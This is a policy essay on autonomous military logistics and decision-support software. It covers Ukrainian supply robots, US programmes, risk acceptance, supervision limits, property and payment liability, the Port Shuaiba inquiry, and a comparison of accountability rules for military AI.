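Logistics systems do not yet coordinate trucks and drones without human approval. Solis describes a future system in which an aircraft takes over a truck's delivery if the truck turns back from a threat, without waiting for a commander. This would get supplies to the stranded unit quickly, but if the aircraft had been about to carry medicine to another unit, the software would have chosen between two units in danger.

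### Moving goods without a driver

Ukraine has made unmanned resupply routine. Its ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (LB.ua, *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць*, 2026). The October total was more than ten times the 2,931 missions completed in November 2025 (Kabachynskyi, *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month*, 2026). Most of the robots carry supplies or evacuate the wounded. Tencore, a manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 of them, said only "a very small number" had combat roles (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*, 2026).

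Small attack drones caused this change by making the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, as the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) explains. A commander can risk a robot on a road where she would not risk a driver, so she may approve more supply runs, including some that are unlikely to succeed.

Ukraine's defence ministry says a ground robot carries only 200 to 300 kilograms, so the unit in the example would need between 133 and 200 full loads to move the 40 tonnes it uses each day. All of Ukraine's ground robots averaged about 1,013 missions a day in October. LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) relays a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that one special operations unit's robots delivered just over 41 tonnes in the whole summer, which is about one day's supply for the unit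 in the example. The robots also rescued 45 soldiers, and even a few hundred kilograms of water and ammunition can keep an isolated position going. Small Wars Journal puts the robots' share of Ukraine's front-line logistics at roughly 80 per cent, which is probably realistic only for the last stretch to forward positions.

Most of these ground robots decide very little. People choose the cargo, the time and the route, and an operator steers the robot remotely. Ukraine contracted more than 22,000 ground robots in the first part of 2026 and continues to need trained operators, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

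Ukrainian soldiers are also starting to let software do the driving. In November a National Guard regiment said it had carried out the world's first combat mission with an AI-guided ground robot. The robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres without an operator intervening, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to build a three-dimensional model, so they still chose the route and the software mainly handled steering and obstacles. The regiment's account is the only evidence so far. A large advantage of such a robot is that it can keep going when the enemy jams its radio link. But if the enemy captures its destination while the link is down, nobody can call the robot back.

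The US Army is mostly still testing autonomous logistics. An article by Charlie Phelps, a Special Forces officer, for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a programme to fit supply trucks with self-driving equipment, which companies are still prototyping. The Army hopes this will let a division's truck company move 50 per cent more. It is also paying for kits that would let older Black Hawk helicopters fly supplies without a crew. In an exercise in April 2025, an unmanned boat brought a loaded unmanned vehicle ashore. Phelps says people ran the operation from thousands of miles away, so it is unclear how much the machines did on their own.

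Phelps begins with a fictional battle on the Philippine island of Luzon. A logistics officer in Australia sends out noisy decoy boats and drones to attract enemy missiles, while an autonomous vessel and a cargo drone slip through with supplies. The AI makes the small navigation decisions while the officer watches, ready to step in. The officer himself makes the most serious choice in the story, which is to draw enemy fire towards a different island, where there may be people. In most armies today, a combat commander would make that decision.

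### False records and planted data

An error in the stock records can cause a shortage without any change in the fighting. Suppose the unit that reorders at 148 tonnes has 60 tonnes fewer than its records show. The software places the order when only 88 tonnes are left. The unit uses an average of 120 tonnes before the delivery arrives, so it can expect to run short by 32 tonnes in an ordinary week.

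The F-35 programme has had this kind of problem on a large scale. GAO found that the Pentagon had no records of how many F-35 parts it had bought or where they all were, and warned that the programme could buy parts it already owned.

An enemy who altered the stock figure could cause the same 32-tonne shortage and time it with an attack. There seems to be no confirmed public case of this, but security testing of the F-35's systems has fallen behind. The test office reports that only three of nine planned cyber tests took place in the 2025 fiscal year, mainly because the test team had lost staff. It also reports that the tests found new weaknesses. The programme office said in early 2025 that it had successfully tested the cybersecurity of ALIS and ODIN over the previous year. Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition and logistics, told the June conference that the Army still had to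 work out how to control "the trust and validity" of its data.

An enemy can also mislead the software without hacking it, even when every entry in its database is accurate. In the truck example, the program that maximises tonnage would send nothing to B even if B's route succeeded 94 per cent of the time, because A's is slightly better. A few well-placed ambushes could therefore cut B off. The enemy could also leave the road to A alone for a month, until its record looked excellent and all ten trucks were using it, and then attack.

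Danger on a route can change quickly even without deception. Ukraine says its drones hit 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). The monthly figure rose from 215 in March to 511 in August. Russia may have sent out more robots, so the risk to each one may not have risen as much. Planners need to know how many robots set out and how many failed, but Ukraine's own totals don't provide this because they come from a system that gives points for successful missions.

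### Deliveries that reveal an attack

Supplies have to move before an offensive, and the enemy may be watching. Solis points out that convoys on predictable routes are easy to observe and target, and he expects smaller loads and varied flight paths to make the pattern harder to recognize. They probably would, but if robots begin to take three times as much ammunition and blood to one sector, an enemy who counts them can still guess that an offensive is coming.

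Better forecasting could make this worse. Mohan wants algorithms to use operational plans as well as past consumption, so that supplies are in place before units need them. The more accurate the forecasts, the more closely deliveries match the plan. Anyone who gains access to the forecasts might also learn where and when an attack is planned without seeing any orders.

A commander can hide the pattern by sending supplies where she doesn't need them, but this ties up trucks. If she sends four of her ten trucks to a quiet sector as a deception, she has six left for the units that will fight. Software that maximises useful deliveries would never propose such a deception. She could also keep the plan out of the system, but the forecast would then still assume 40 tonnes a day when her troops would be using 80 from the first morning of the attack.

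## Who oversees autonomous logistics, and who answers when it fails?

If one of the colonel's driverless trucks carried a gun that chose its own targets, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, would normally require three senior Pentagon officials to approve it before development and again before use. The directive excludes "unarmed platforms" and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a truck carrying blood or a program that orders spare parts. The previous version referred to "manned and unmanned platforms." According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the new wording clarified that the directive covers only armed systems.

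The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, however much harm they can do. Mounting a machine gun on a supply robot could bring it under the directive, but a heavy driverless truck with no weapon remains excluded, even though it may be more dangerous to civilians on a village road.

The directive may since have changed. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No revised text appears to be public. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, the memorandum's clause holding commanders at every level personally accountable covers censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, not logistics failures such as late deliveries.

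Unarmed systems come under the ordinary rules on procurement, safety, property and finance. The Department of Defense has a safety guide for unmanned systems, but wrote it for engineers, programme managers and testers, not for the commanders who use the systems.

Responsibility for these systems is also moving between organisations. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin work by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes Army orders to create autonomous supply units, speed up work on resupply boats for the 2028 fiscal year, and put one executive in charge of acquiring autonomous systems. That executive could make it clearer who answers for a design, but an officer waiting for a boat that another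 command operates may have very little control over it.

### Before use: testing and risk acceptance

The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires engineers to list a system's hazards and rate each one by severity and probability, which together determine its risk level. Before anyone is exposed to a hazard, a named official must accept the risk, meaning that they decide to operate the system despite the hazard. More serious risks require acceptance by a more senior official.

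The table applies this to a driverless truck that might fail to stop for a pedestrian. The probabilities are hypothetical, and the risk levels follow the standard's suggested numerical ranges.

| Chance of a fatal accident over one truck's life | Risk level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| 1 in 2,000 | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
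| 1 in 2 million | Medium | The programme manager |

The programme manager also accepts low risks, but a hazard that can kill never rates as low unless engineers eliminate it. AcqNotes' *element 7 accept risk and document*, a reference page that reproduces part of the standard, adds that a representative of future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The list of signatories comes from an older Pentagon instruction. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) incorporated and replaced that instruction's engineering rules.

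The system lets investigators identify who signed for the risk, but the estimate that determines who must sign can be weak. To be 95 per cent confident from testing alone that a truck's lifetime risk of a fatal accident was below 1 in 2,000, the Army would have to run about 6,000 trucks to the end of their service lives without one. Engineers therefore rely largely on simulations, component tests and judgement. A slightly more optimistic estimate can move the signature down a level, from someone who oversees many programmes to someone whose career depends on this one. Fleet size also matters, because at a risk of 1 in 2,000 per truck, a fleet of 1,000 has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one fatal accident.

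Officials accept a risk for a particular version of the system in particular conditions. If they accepted it for a fenced depot, a commander can't assume that their acceptance covers a town where children walk to school. If new evidence from accidents or users raises the estimated risk, officials have to accept it again.

Software updates make autonomous logistics harder to oversee. Under a Pentagon rule in force since 8 September 2026, a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, and teams must record which models and versions they used. Developers remain accountable for code that AI wrote, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains. These rules help to trace a faulty update, but a commander can't learn from them whether the latest update made the trucks slower to brake.

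The safety standard also requires less rigorous checks on software that only informs a person's decision. Suppose a failure in either of the colonel's systems could kill someone. If engineers skip the required checks, the standard rates the risk as high for software that steers a truck but medium for a forecast that only influences the staff. A programme manager can accept a medium risk. The lower rating makes sense if the staff examine the forecast, but if they let the software place every order, it has more influence than the rating reflects. However, the standard's higher categories concern control over hardware, so a program that sends too little blood without anyone noticing doesn't fit them well.

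### During use: limits, supervision and stopping

A headquarters can let software place routine orders and send any above a set limit to an officer. Suppose the software handles 2,000 orders a day for one brigade, and 5 per cent exceed the limit. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes the officer five hours. If he takes over two more brigades of the same size, he needs 15 hours a day, so he'll have to hurry, get help or ask for a higher limit. Raising the limit for this reason would base it on the number of staff available rather than the risk of a bad order.

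A limit on large orders also does not catch missing orders. When the colonel's software delayed the blood, the delay cost nothing and exceeded no limit. A better safeguard would have been a minimum stock of blood that the software could not lower without her approval.

Remote supervision of vehicles has a similar capacity problem. In a simple hypothetical case, each truck needs help once an hour for three minutes, or 5 per cent of the time, and the trucks' problems are unrelated.

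| Trucks per supervisor | Supervisor's time spent helping | Chance that another truck already needs help when one calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 37% |
| 20 | 100% | 62% |

The last column ignores time spent waiting, so the real figures are worse. With 20 trucks, the supervisor has no spare time even on an average day. Problems in war also tend to happen at the same time. If the enemy jams the whole convoy and all 20 trucks need help at once, the last one waits 57 minutes.

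The supervisor also needs to know when he may stop a truck. Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon that can't finish an attack within its set time and area to break off or ask its operator. Stopping is usually safer for a weapon, but a supply truck that stops on an exposed road may be destroyed, and the soldiers waiting for it may run out of blood for transfusions. So the choice between going on, turning back and waiting should depend on the cargo and the route. The colonel could make that choice for each mission, but if she doesn't, the truck will follow a default that an engineer chose. Somebody also has to be able to override the setting when a crowd gathers in front of the truck, and the supervisor may not notice the crowd while watching 20 vehicles.

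If the system fails completely, the brigade needs people who can do the work without it. If it has ten trucks that carry 5 tonnes each but has kept only three drivers, it can move 15 tonnes per trip and needs three trips to supply a unit that uses 40 tonnes a day. Three trips may be possible on a quiet road but impossible under fire. Drivers also need practice, vehicles with cabs, and a list of each unit's supplies that they can read when the network is down. A commander who dismisses her drivers to save money weakens this fallback, even if nothing goes wrong until months later.

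The Army also wants soldiers to repair the software themselves. Ingraham, its acquisition chief, thinks a person who can change code in the field is probably as valuable as one who can turn a wrench, DefenseScoop reports. A soldier who changes the code to get the trucks moving again could save lives, but he would also create an untested version of the software whose risk nobody had accepted.

### Afterwards: counts, samples and investigations

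The simplest check is to count the stock and compare it with the records. A count can reveal a delivery that the software recorded but that never arrived. Counts become less useful if the same few clerks have to cover more stores, because an error can then go unnoticed for months between visits.

The military may no longer count some equipment individually. According to *Pentagon Revamps Drone Policy to Speed Battlefield Deployment*, a page on the news aggregator Particle.news, Hegseth reclassified small drones as consumables and removed them from the systems that track durable property. He also allowed colonels and Navy captains to buy and test them. The reclassification is sensible for a cheap drone that will last a week, and a colonel who chooses a drone is now more clearly responsible for it. But if a drone disappears while carrying blood, an investigation may have no property record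 to start from.

Auditors can't check every automated order, so they take samples. If the software places 10,000 orders a month and 100 are wrong, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If only ten are wrong, the chance is about 10 per cent. Rare mistakes may be deadly, so the auditor should check every order for blood but only a sample of the orders for tyres.

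If the number of orders grows tenfold at the same error rate and the auditor still checks 100, she'll still find one wrong order on average, but 999 others will remain instead of 99. Even checking every order wouldn't reveal the ones the software should have placed but didn't. To find those, she has to ask units what they ran out of.

The US Army separates safety investigations, which are meant to prevent further accidents, from inquiries that can lead to discipline. A witness in a safety investigation may be promised that commanders won't use her statement against her. The promise makes people more likely to admit mistakes, but investigators in a later disciplinary inquiry then have to gather their own evidence. Autonomous vehicles could reduce the number of investigations. When a manned truck goes off a bridge, someone is usually hurt and the Army has to find out why it crashed. If no one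 was aboard, the Army may treat the crash as only a loss of equipment, even if the same fault could have killed a pedestrian.

### Who signs for the property?

Armies have long held particular people responsible for lost and damaged supplies. The US Army uses five categories of responsibility. One is called command responsibility, which in this context means only a commander's duty to ensure that her unit uses and cares for its property properly.

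Suppose a brigade's software orders 4,000 batteries instead of 400, and nobody reviews the order. Each battery costs $250, so the surplus costs $900,000. The extra batteries don't fit in the store, so they sit outside until the sun ruins them.

| Responsibility | Who has it | In the battery case |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The commander | The colonel, if she tolerated poor storage or weak controls |
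| Supervisory | Anyone whose subordinates use or keep the property | The logistics officer, if he ignored the overflow |
| Direct | A person who formally accepts the property, often by signing for it | Whoever signed for the batteries |
| Custodial | The person looking after stored property | The storeroom sergeant |
| Personal | Whoever holds or uses an item | Nobody, since no one had taken the batteries |

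The Army can then open a financial liability investigation. To make someone pay, it must show that property was lost or damaged, that the person was responsible for the property, and that his negligence or more serious fault caused the loss. The charge is usually limited to one month's basic pay, though an officer formally accountable for the stock can owe the full amount.

This works fairly well for the storeroom sergeant, who could have covered the batteries, but badly for the order itself. If a regulation required the logistics officer to review orders above $50,000, he was careless to skip the check. If the brigade's rules let the software order any amount, he followed them, and the main fault lies with whoever wrote them, who may never have been responsible for the batteries. If the sergeant stores all 4,000 safely, the Army has bought 3,600 batteries it doesn't need but has lost no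 property.

These rules are even less likely to hold anyone accountable for a missing order, because no property is lost. The Army could open a financial liability investigation into someone who left a box of blood in the sun, but not into a failure to order the blood.

Driverless trucks raise the same problem. A driver is personally responsible for his truck. If a driverless truck goes into a river, investigators could look at the remote supervisor, but he may have been following orders by helping another of his 20 vehicles. It would be fairer to ask who assigned him that many.

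### Who answers for the payment?

The rules on public money are stricter. In the US government, a certifying officer vouches that a payment is legal and correct. If the payment is improper, she normally owes the government the whole amount, even without proof that she was careless. The government can relieve her of the debt, for example if she relied on official records and could not have discovered the error with reasonable care. Officials who give her information can also be liable if they are negligent.

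She would probably owe nothing for the batteries. The supplier delivered 4,000 at the agreed price, so the payment was correct even though the order was foolish. If the software had recorded 4,000 batteries but only 400 had arrived, the payment would be wrong and she would need relief.

The government faced this problem earlier with automated payments. In 1977 GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, recognised that a certifying officer can't personally check every payment a computer makes, so it wanted agencies to give her evidence that the whole system worked. Congress had already allowed agencies to check some payments by sampling. A named person therefore still answers for each payment, but she does so by showing that she had good reason to trust the system and did the checks expected of her.

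Armed forces could treat automated supply orders the same way. A named logistics officer would certify each month that the ordering software worked, after reviewing its error rate, its latest updates and the results of stock counts. He would have to suspend the software if he lacked that evidence. The comparison is limited because an auditor can establish exactly what the government owed a supplier, while the amount of blood needed tomorrow depends on a battle that hasn't happened. The officer could therefore be held accountable for the quality of his checks, but not for the accuracy of every forecast.

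### When people are harmed

Property and payment rules are meant to protect public money, so they do little to address the deaths of the two soldiers who had no blood for transfusion. Their families generally can't sue the US government, because since 1950 the Supreme Court has barred claims for injuries that arise from military service. The deaths would most likely be examined in a military inquiry into whether someone neglected a duty, such as keeping a minimum stock.

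Medical evacuation adds legal limits on what the software may optimise. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. A program that sent robots first to the soldiers most likely to fight again would probably break this rule if it left more urgent cases waiting. A robot also may not carry ammunition while marked with a red cross, so one that takes ammunition forward and brings wounded soldiers back needs clear rules about when it is a medical vehicle. A remote supervisor also can't treat a patient who stops breathing on the way.

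Forecasts based on past consumption can easily miss prisoners. If a brigade captures 500 soldiers in a morning, it needs about 1,500 more meals a day. The Third Geneva Convention requires enough food to keep prisoners in good health, and the state holding them is responsible for their treatment whatever the individual guards do. A commander who knew prisoners were going hungry and did nothing could face criminal charges, while one who did not know because the software had no category for prisoners might be guilty only of neglect.

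An occupying force also has to ensure food and medical supplies for civilians as far as its means allow. Allocation software that counts only military units would allocate nothing to civilians. The state could not use that omission as a defence, and a commander who has been told about the shortage can't keep blaming the software. Deliberately starving civilians as a method of war is a crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove the intention, and the absence of civilians from a database does not prove it.

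The United States can compensate people abroad for harm its forces cause outside combat, including in road accidents, and agreements with host countries often set out who pays. A family whose child was hit by a driverless truck could therefore seek compensation without proving a war crime. But if the truck was taking ammunition to a battle, officials might treat the accident as part of combat and refuse to pay. Prosecuting the truck's supervisor would be harder than prosecuting an ordinary driver, because the child may not have appeared on the supervisor's screen until it was too late.

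### The attack on Port Shuaiba

An attack on a US logistics headquarters in Kuwait shows how little accountability can follow even when people made the main decisions. AI had no reported role in it. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, an Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six soldiers from the 103rd Expeditionary Sustainment Command, an Army Reserve unit from Iowa that manages supplies and transport.

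Before the war, commanders moved the unit's operations centre from a nearby Army base to the commercial port, to spread out forces that Iran might attack. They thought Iran would be less likely to strike a working port. But soldiers had seen US intelligence that put the site on an Iranian target list, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* relays reports that the unit asked for more protection against drones in the week before the attack but never got it. A complaint by Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded there, alleges that a commanding general heard about the drone threat at least three times and that "each warning was dismissed".

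On the morning of the attack, soldiers sheltered in bunkers from seven o'clock until a loudspeaker announced "all clear" at about 9.38. They took off their helmets and went back to work. About 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof. Radar had not detected it, so no alarm sounded.

The Army's report of nearly 400 pages concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent deaths and injuries. The parts the Army did not black out contain no recommended discipline, only commendations, according to the Associated Press account in The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army has a serious argument, because it was under what the report calls the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, and its defences stopped most of the Iranian weapons.

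"Every effort" is still hard to reconcile with the sworn statements in the same report. Major General John Hinson, who oversaw logistics for US Central Command, described adequate bunkers with upgraded doors and barriers around the building. A soldier told investigators that his group's bunker had no doors, that they were still filling sandbags when the war began, and that he knew of no air defence. The report's conclusion does not settle whether the two men were describing different bunkers or one of them was wrong.

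The two sides also measure medical care differently. The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* quotes an anonymous US official who said the port had six medics for 165 soldiers, twice the usual number for an infantry company of 140. Ramsbottom's complaint says there was no doctor, no fixed aid station and only one ambulance. After the attack, soldiers searched for hospitals on their phones and drove the wounded there themselves, while the keys to some vehicles were in the destroyed building. Six medics may have been enough to treat people on the spot, but moving dozens of casualties also required an evacuation plan.

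The official also said that the inquiry was meant to establish the facts of the attack, not wrongdoing, which would have required a different kind of investigation. So the lack of any recommendation for discipline is weak evidence that nobody was at fault. Officers told the Associated Press that Hinson and Brigadier General Clint Barnes, who led the 103rd, went ahead with the move knowing that the port lacked drone defences. The two generals were following orders from US Army Central and Central Command. US Army Central then started the investigation, and its deputy commander briefed the families. An inquiry into a driverless convoy could have the same weakness if the headquarters that set the number of trucks per supervisor also decided what the investigators would ask.

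The investigation ended in June, but the families did not receive briefings until mid-November. Some relatives told CBS News that they still did not know why the unit had moved to the port when most other troops were leaving Kuwait. Ramsbottom has asked Congress for an outside investigation. At the start of December, it was unclear whether the Army itself would look into possible misconduct.

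## Which rules and procedures keep a named person answerable?

A rule can produce plenty of paperwork without making anyone answerable. The Army's long report on Port Shuaiba, for example, does not make clear who will answer for moving the unit there. Four questions help to show whether a rule makes someone answerable. Does it name a person, or at least a post that one person holds? Does it preserve a record of what that person knew and did? Does a serious failure trigger an inquiry by someone outside the chain of command? Can the person face consequences?

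If investigators know which colonel made a decision but have no record of what she saw, they have to guess. If they have the record but report to the general who set her staffing, they may blame her without examining the general's role.

The table applies the tests to the main policies and a bill before the US Congress, counting only what each adds to ordinary military discipline.

| Arrangement | Names a person | Preserves a record | Triggers an independent inquiry | Carries a consequence |
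|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, the officials who approve an autonomous weapon | Partly: technology and data must be auditable | No | No |
| US AI ethics principles (2020) | No, they cover all personnel | Partly: methods and documentation must be auditable | No | No |
| US AI strategy (January 2026) | Yes, one leader per main project | Mainly of progress | No | None for harm |
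| US memo on Maven (March 2026) | Offices more than people | None reported | No | No |
| US presidential memorandum (June 2026) | Commanders and agency heads, for civil liberties | Reporting rules to follow | No | Yes, for companies |
| Senate committee's draft law (June 2026) | No, "commanders and operators" together | Yes, of target-selection data and logic | No, but it creates an incident repository | None reported |
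| Australia's defence AI policy (2025) | Yes, Accountable Officers | Unclear | No | No |
| UK policy on dependable AI (2024) | Yes, a senior officer in each main organisation | Yes, mainly of a system's design and risks | No | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Partly: methods and documentation must be auditable | No | No |
| UN Resolution 79/239 (2024) | No | No | No | No |

Several of these rules and procedures do well at naming a responsible person or keeping records, but none guarantees an independent inquiry, because someone in authority still has to decide to order one.

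### American policy

Responsibility is clearest under Directive 3000.09. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters development. Before troops use it, it must pass a second review, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. If the weapon later kills civilians, investigators can ask these officials which test results they saw. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent, but is then answerable for that decision.

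This review does not cover the colonel's fusion software, which recommends targets but does not fire weapons. The review's scope is also unsettled. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the directive's update, makes commanders accountable only for protecting civil liberties. A colonel would breach it by using AI to spy on Americans unlawfully, but not by carelessly bombing a clinic.

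The memorandum is tougher on companies. As far as the law allows, the government must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, including the requirement that AI be reliable and controllable. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year for products they badly need. A firm whose software kept mislabelling clinics could in theory lose its contract, but the Pentagon would find it hard to drop a platform with more than 100,000 users.

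Agencies must also prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If officials record each approval, investigators can identify who approved a particular update.

The 2020 ethics principles cover much more than the directive because they apply to all military AI. They require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they develop and use it. But a dereliction charge needs a definite duty. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the colonel's judgement fell below an appropriate level, but could much more easily prove that she broke an order to open the file on any building that nobody had checked for a year. The principles are therefore hard to enforce against an individual until someone turns them into specific orders.

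The AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 assigns a single accountable leader to each of seven main projects, one of which aims to build AI agents for battle management and decision support. These leaders are accountable mainly for speed, because the strategy treats delay as a greater risk than AI that does not fully do what its users intend. The strategy also sets up a board that can waive internal requirements unless Congress has written them into law. If the board waived a test that would have revealed the missing inspection date on the colonel's screen, its members would owe as full an explanation as she does. To judge the members, an inquiry would need their written reasons for the waiver.

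### Who owns Maven's mistakes?

In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own budget line. His memo, described in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), moves administration and oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to a Maven office under the chief digital and AI officer. The under secretary for research and engineering takes over as authorising official, the person who accepts the security risk of running a computer system.

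An investigator would therefore know whom to question if an enemy altered a target file through a known security flaw. But the record of the school in Minab was wrong even though nobody had hacked it. None of the directions DefenseScoop describes makes anyone responsible for the age or accuracy of the intelligence in Maven, the responsibility most relevant to that strike.

The memo may do more for accountability by prompting training. Probasco, whose study of Maven's early use appears above, told DefenseScoop that program-of-record status signals to the armed services that they should organise training and maintenance. An officer trained to check a record's date can't easily claim later that she didn't know checking it was part of her job.

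Feinberg also asked for a plan that considers putting one manager in charge of the whole effort to connect US sensors, weapons and commanders, with "clear accountability for results". A former senior defence official welcomed the idea because such accountability "seems to have been missing". The former official also warned that Maven could in theory become a platform for commanding strikes, rather than passing targets to people for review. Officials would then have to decide whether Directive 3000.09 and its senior reviews apply to it. The Pentagon declined to explain how the transfer of responsibilities would work, citing operational security.

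### Named officers in Australia and Britain

Australia's 2025 policy assigns responsibility for defence AI to Accountable Officers. Britain's policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), requires the main parts of the Ministry of Defence to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. The British policy covers decision support as well as weapons, and it requires teams to assess and document a system's ethical risks throughout its life.

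Whether an officer who approves software can fairly answer for a strike depends on what she controls. Suppose she approves data fusion software as a research aid for analysts, and a year later a brigade starts approving strikes from its summary screen, but nobody tells her. She signed the original approval but has had no chance to prevent the harm. Holding her accountable would be more useful if brigades had to report each new use to her and she could switch the software off.

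Britain already has a model for keeping named people answerable in military aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer from outside the armed forces, led a review that criticised ten people by name, some of whom worked for contractors, for failings that included poor work on the aircraft's safety assessment. The Ministry of Defence then introduced "duty holders", named people who are personally responsible for keeping the risk to life from an aircraft tolerable. They are expected to stop the flying if they can't keep the risk at that level.

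The duty holder model would transfer fairly well to driverless trucks, because officials can count their accidents. It is less suited to targeting, because a duty holder for aircraft protects crews and people on the ground from accidents, while a strike is meant to kill someone. An armed force could still appoint a duty holder for the accuracy of target records, who could suspend any target whose file is too old.

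An independent inquiry can lead to consequences for commanders, as it did in Australia. In 2016 the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, who works outside the chain of command, began an inquiry into killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, led the inquiry, which reported in 2020 that it had found credible information about 39 unlawful killings. Brereton generally did not find that senior commanders knew of the crimes, but he held that they bore moral responsibility for what happened under their command. In 2024 the defence minister cancelled the honours of several officers who had held command.

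Those officers lost medals they valued without anyone having to prove a crime against them. But the inquiry began only after the head of the army asked for one, and they lost the medals eight years later. A policy could shorten the delay by requiring an outside inquiry whenever an AI-supported strike kills more than a set number of civilians. Its weakness is that the headquarters that carried out the strike often supplies the casualty count.

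### International commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration isn't legally binding, but endorsing states agree that personnel should take "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy and use military AI. Directive 3000.09 uses the same phrase for people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons.

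The declaration does not define "appropriate care". A lawyer could read the phrase as the care a reasonable person in the same post would take. The colonel would fall short of that standard if she skipped a check that most commanders make, even if she intended no harm and committed no war crime. A government could read the phrase as whatever care its own armed forces think appropriate, which would add almost nothing to existing practice.

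The declaration's phrase "appropriate care" is valuable mainly for the range of people it covers. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, which may not include an engineer who chose the alert threshold a year earlier. A standard of appropriate care in development would cover that engineer. A state that took the declaration seriously could write the standard into its contracts and orders, and an engineer or officer who ignored it could then lose a job or face discipline.

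In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 by a large majority, affirming that international law applies to military AI throughout the life of a system. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, particularly on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, so decision support and logistics receive some of the attention that usually goes to those weapons. His report followed in 2025, and the Assembly then arranged informal talks for 2026. The resolution assigns no duty to any commander. It may help most by giving governments a forum to agree on what records to keep, since two allies that use the same platform would struggle to investigate a joint strike if only one of them stored what its officers saw.

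### Inspectors general and Congress

An inspector general partly fills the missing column in the table. The Pentagon's inspector general, who reviewed its civilian-harm programme in May 2026, does not work for the command that carried out a strike, but can only recommend discipline. The defence secretary can also stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, and nearly any inquiry into a target would need both. To do so, he must decide that national security requires it and explain this to Congress. President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen counterparts in other departments.

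The civilian-harm programme also shows the limits of a legal duty without a penalty. Congress required the Pentagon to make a senior civilian official responsible for civilian-casualty policy, and later required a centre of expertise on protecting civilians. Neither requirement prevented the cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team.

Congress is now considering rules for AI itself in the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate committee's draft would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of target-selection data and logic. The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

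The requirement for records is the most useful part. Records could show whether an analyst's warning reached the colonel, if the final definitions cover decision support and the records include what each person saw. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies, so officials may have many more systems to test with far fewer people.

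Senator Mark Kelly added a measure to a defense bill intended to secure "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that the measure would write Directive 3000.09 into law. The Pentagon could then no longer remove the human role by revising its own directive. The Arms Control Association traces most of the committee's wording to a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial portions to one that Kelly wrote with a House member.

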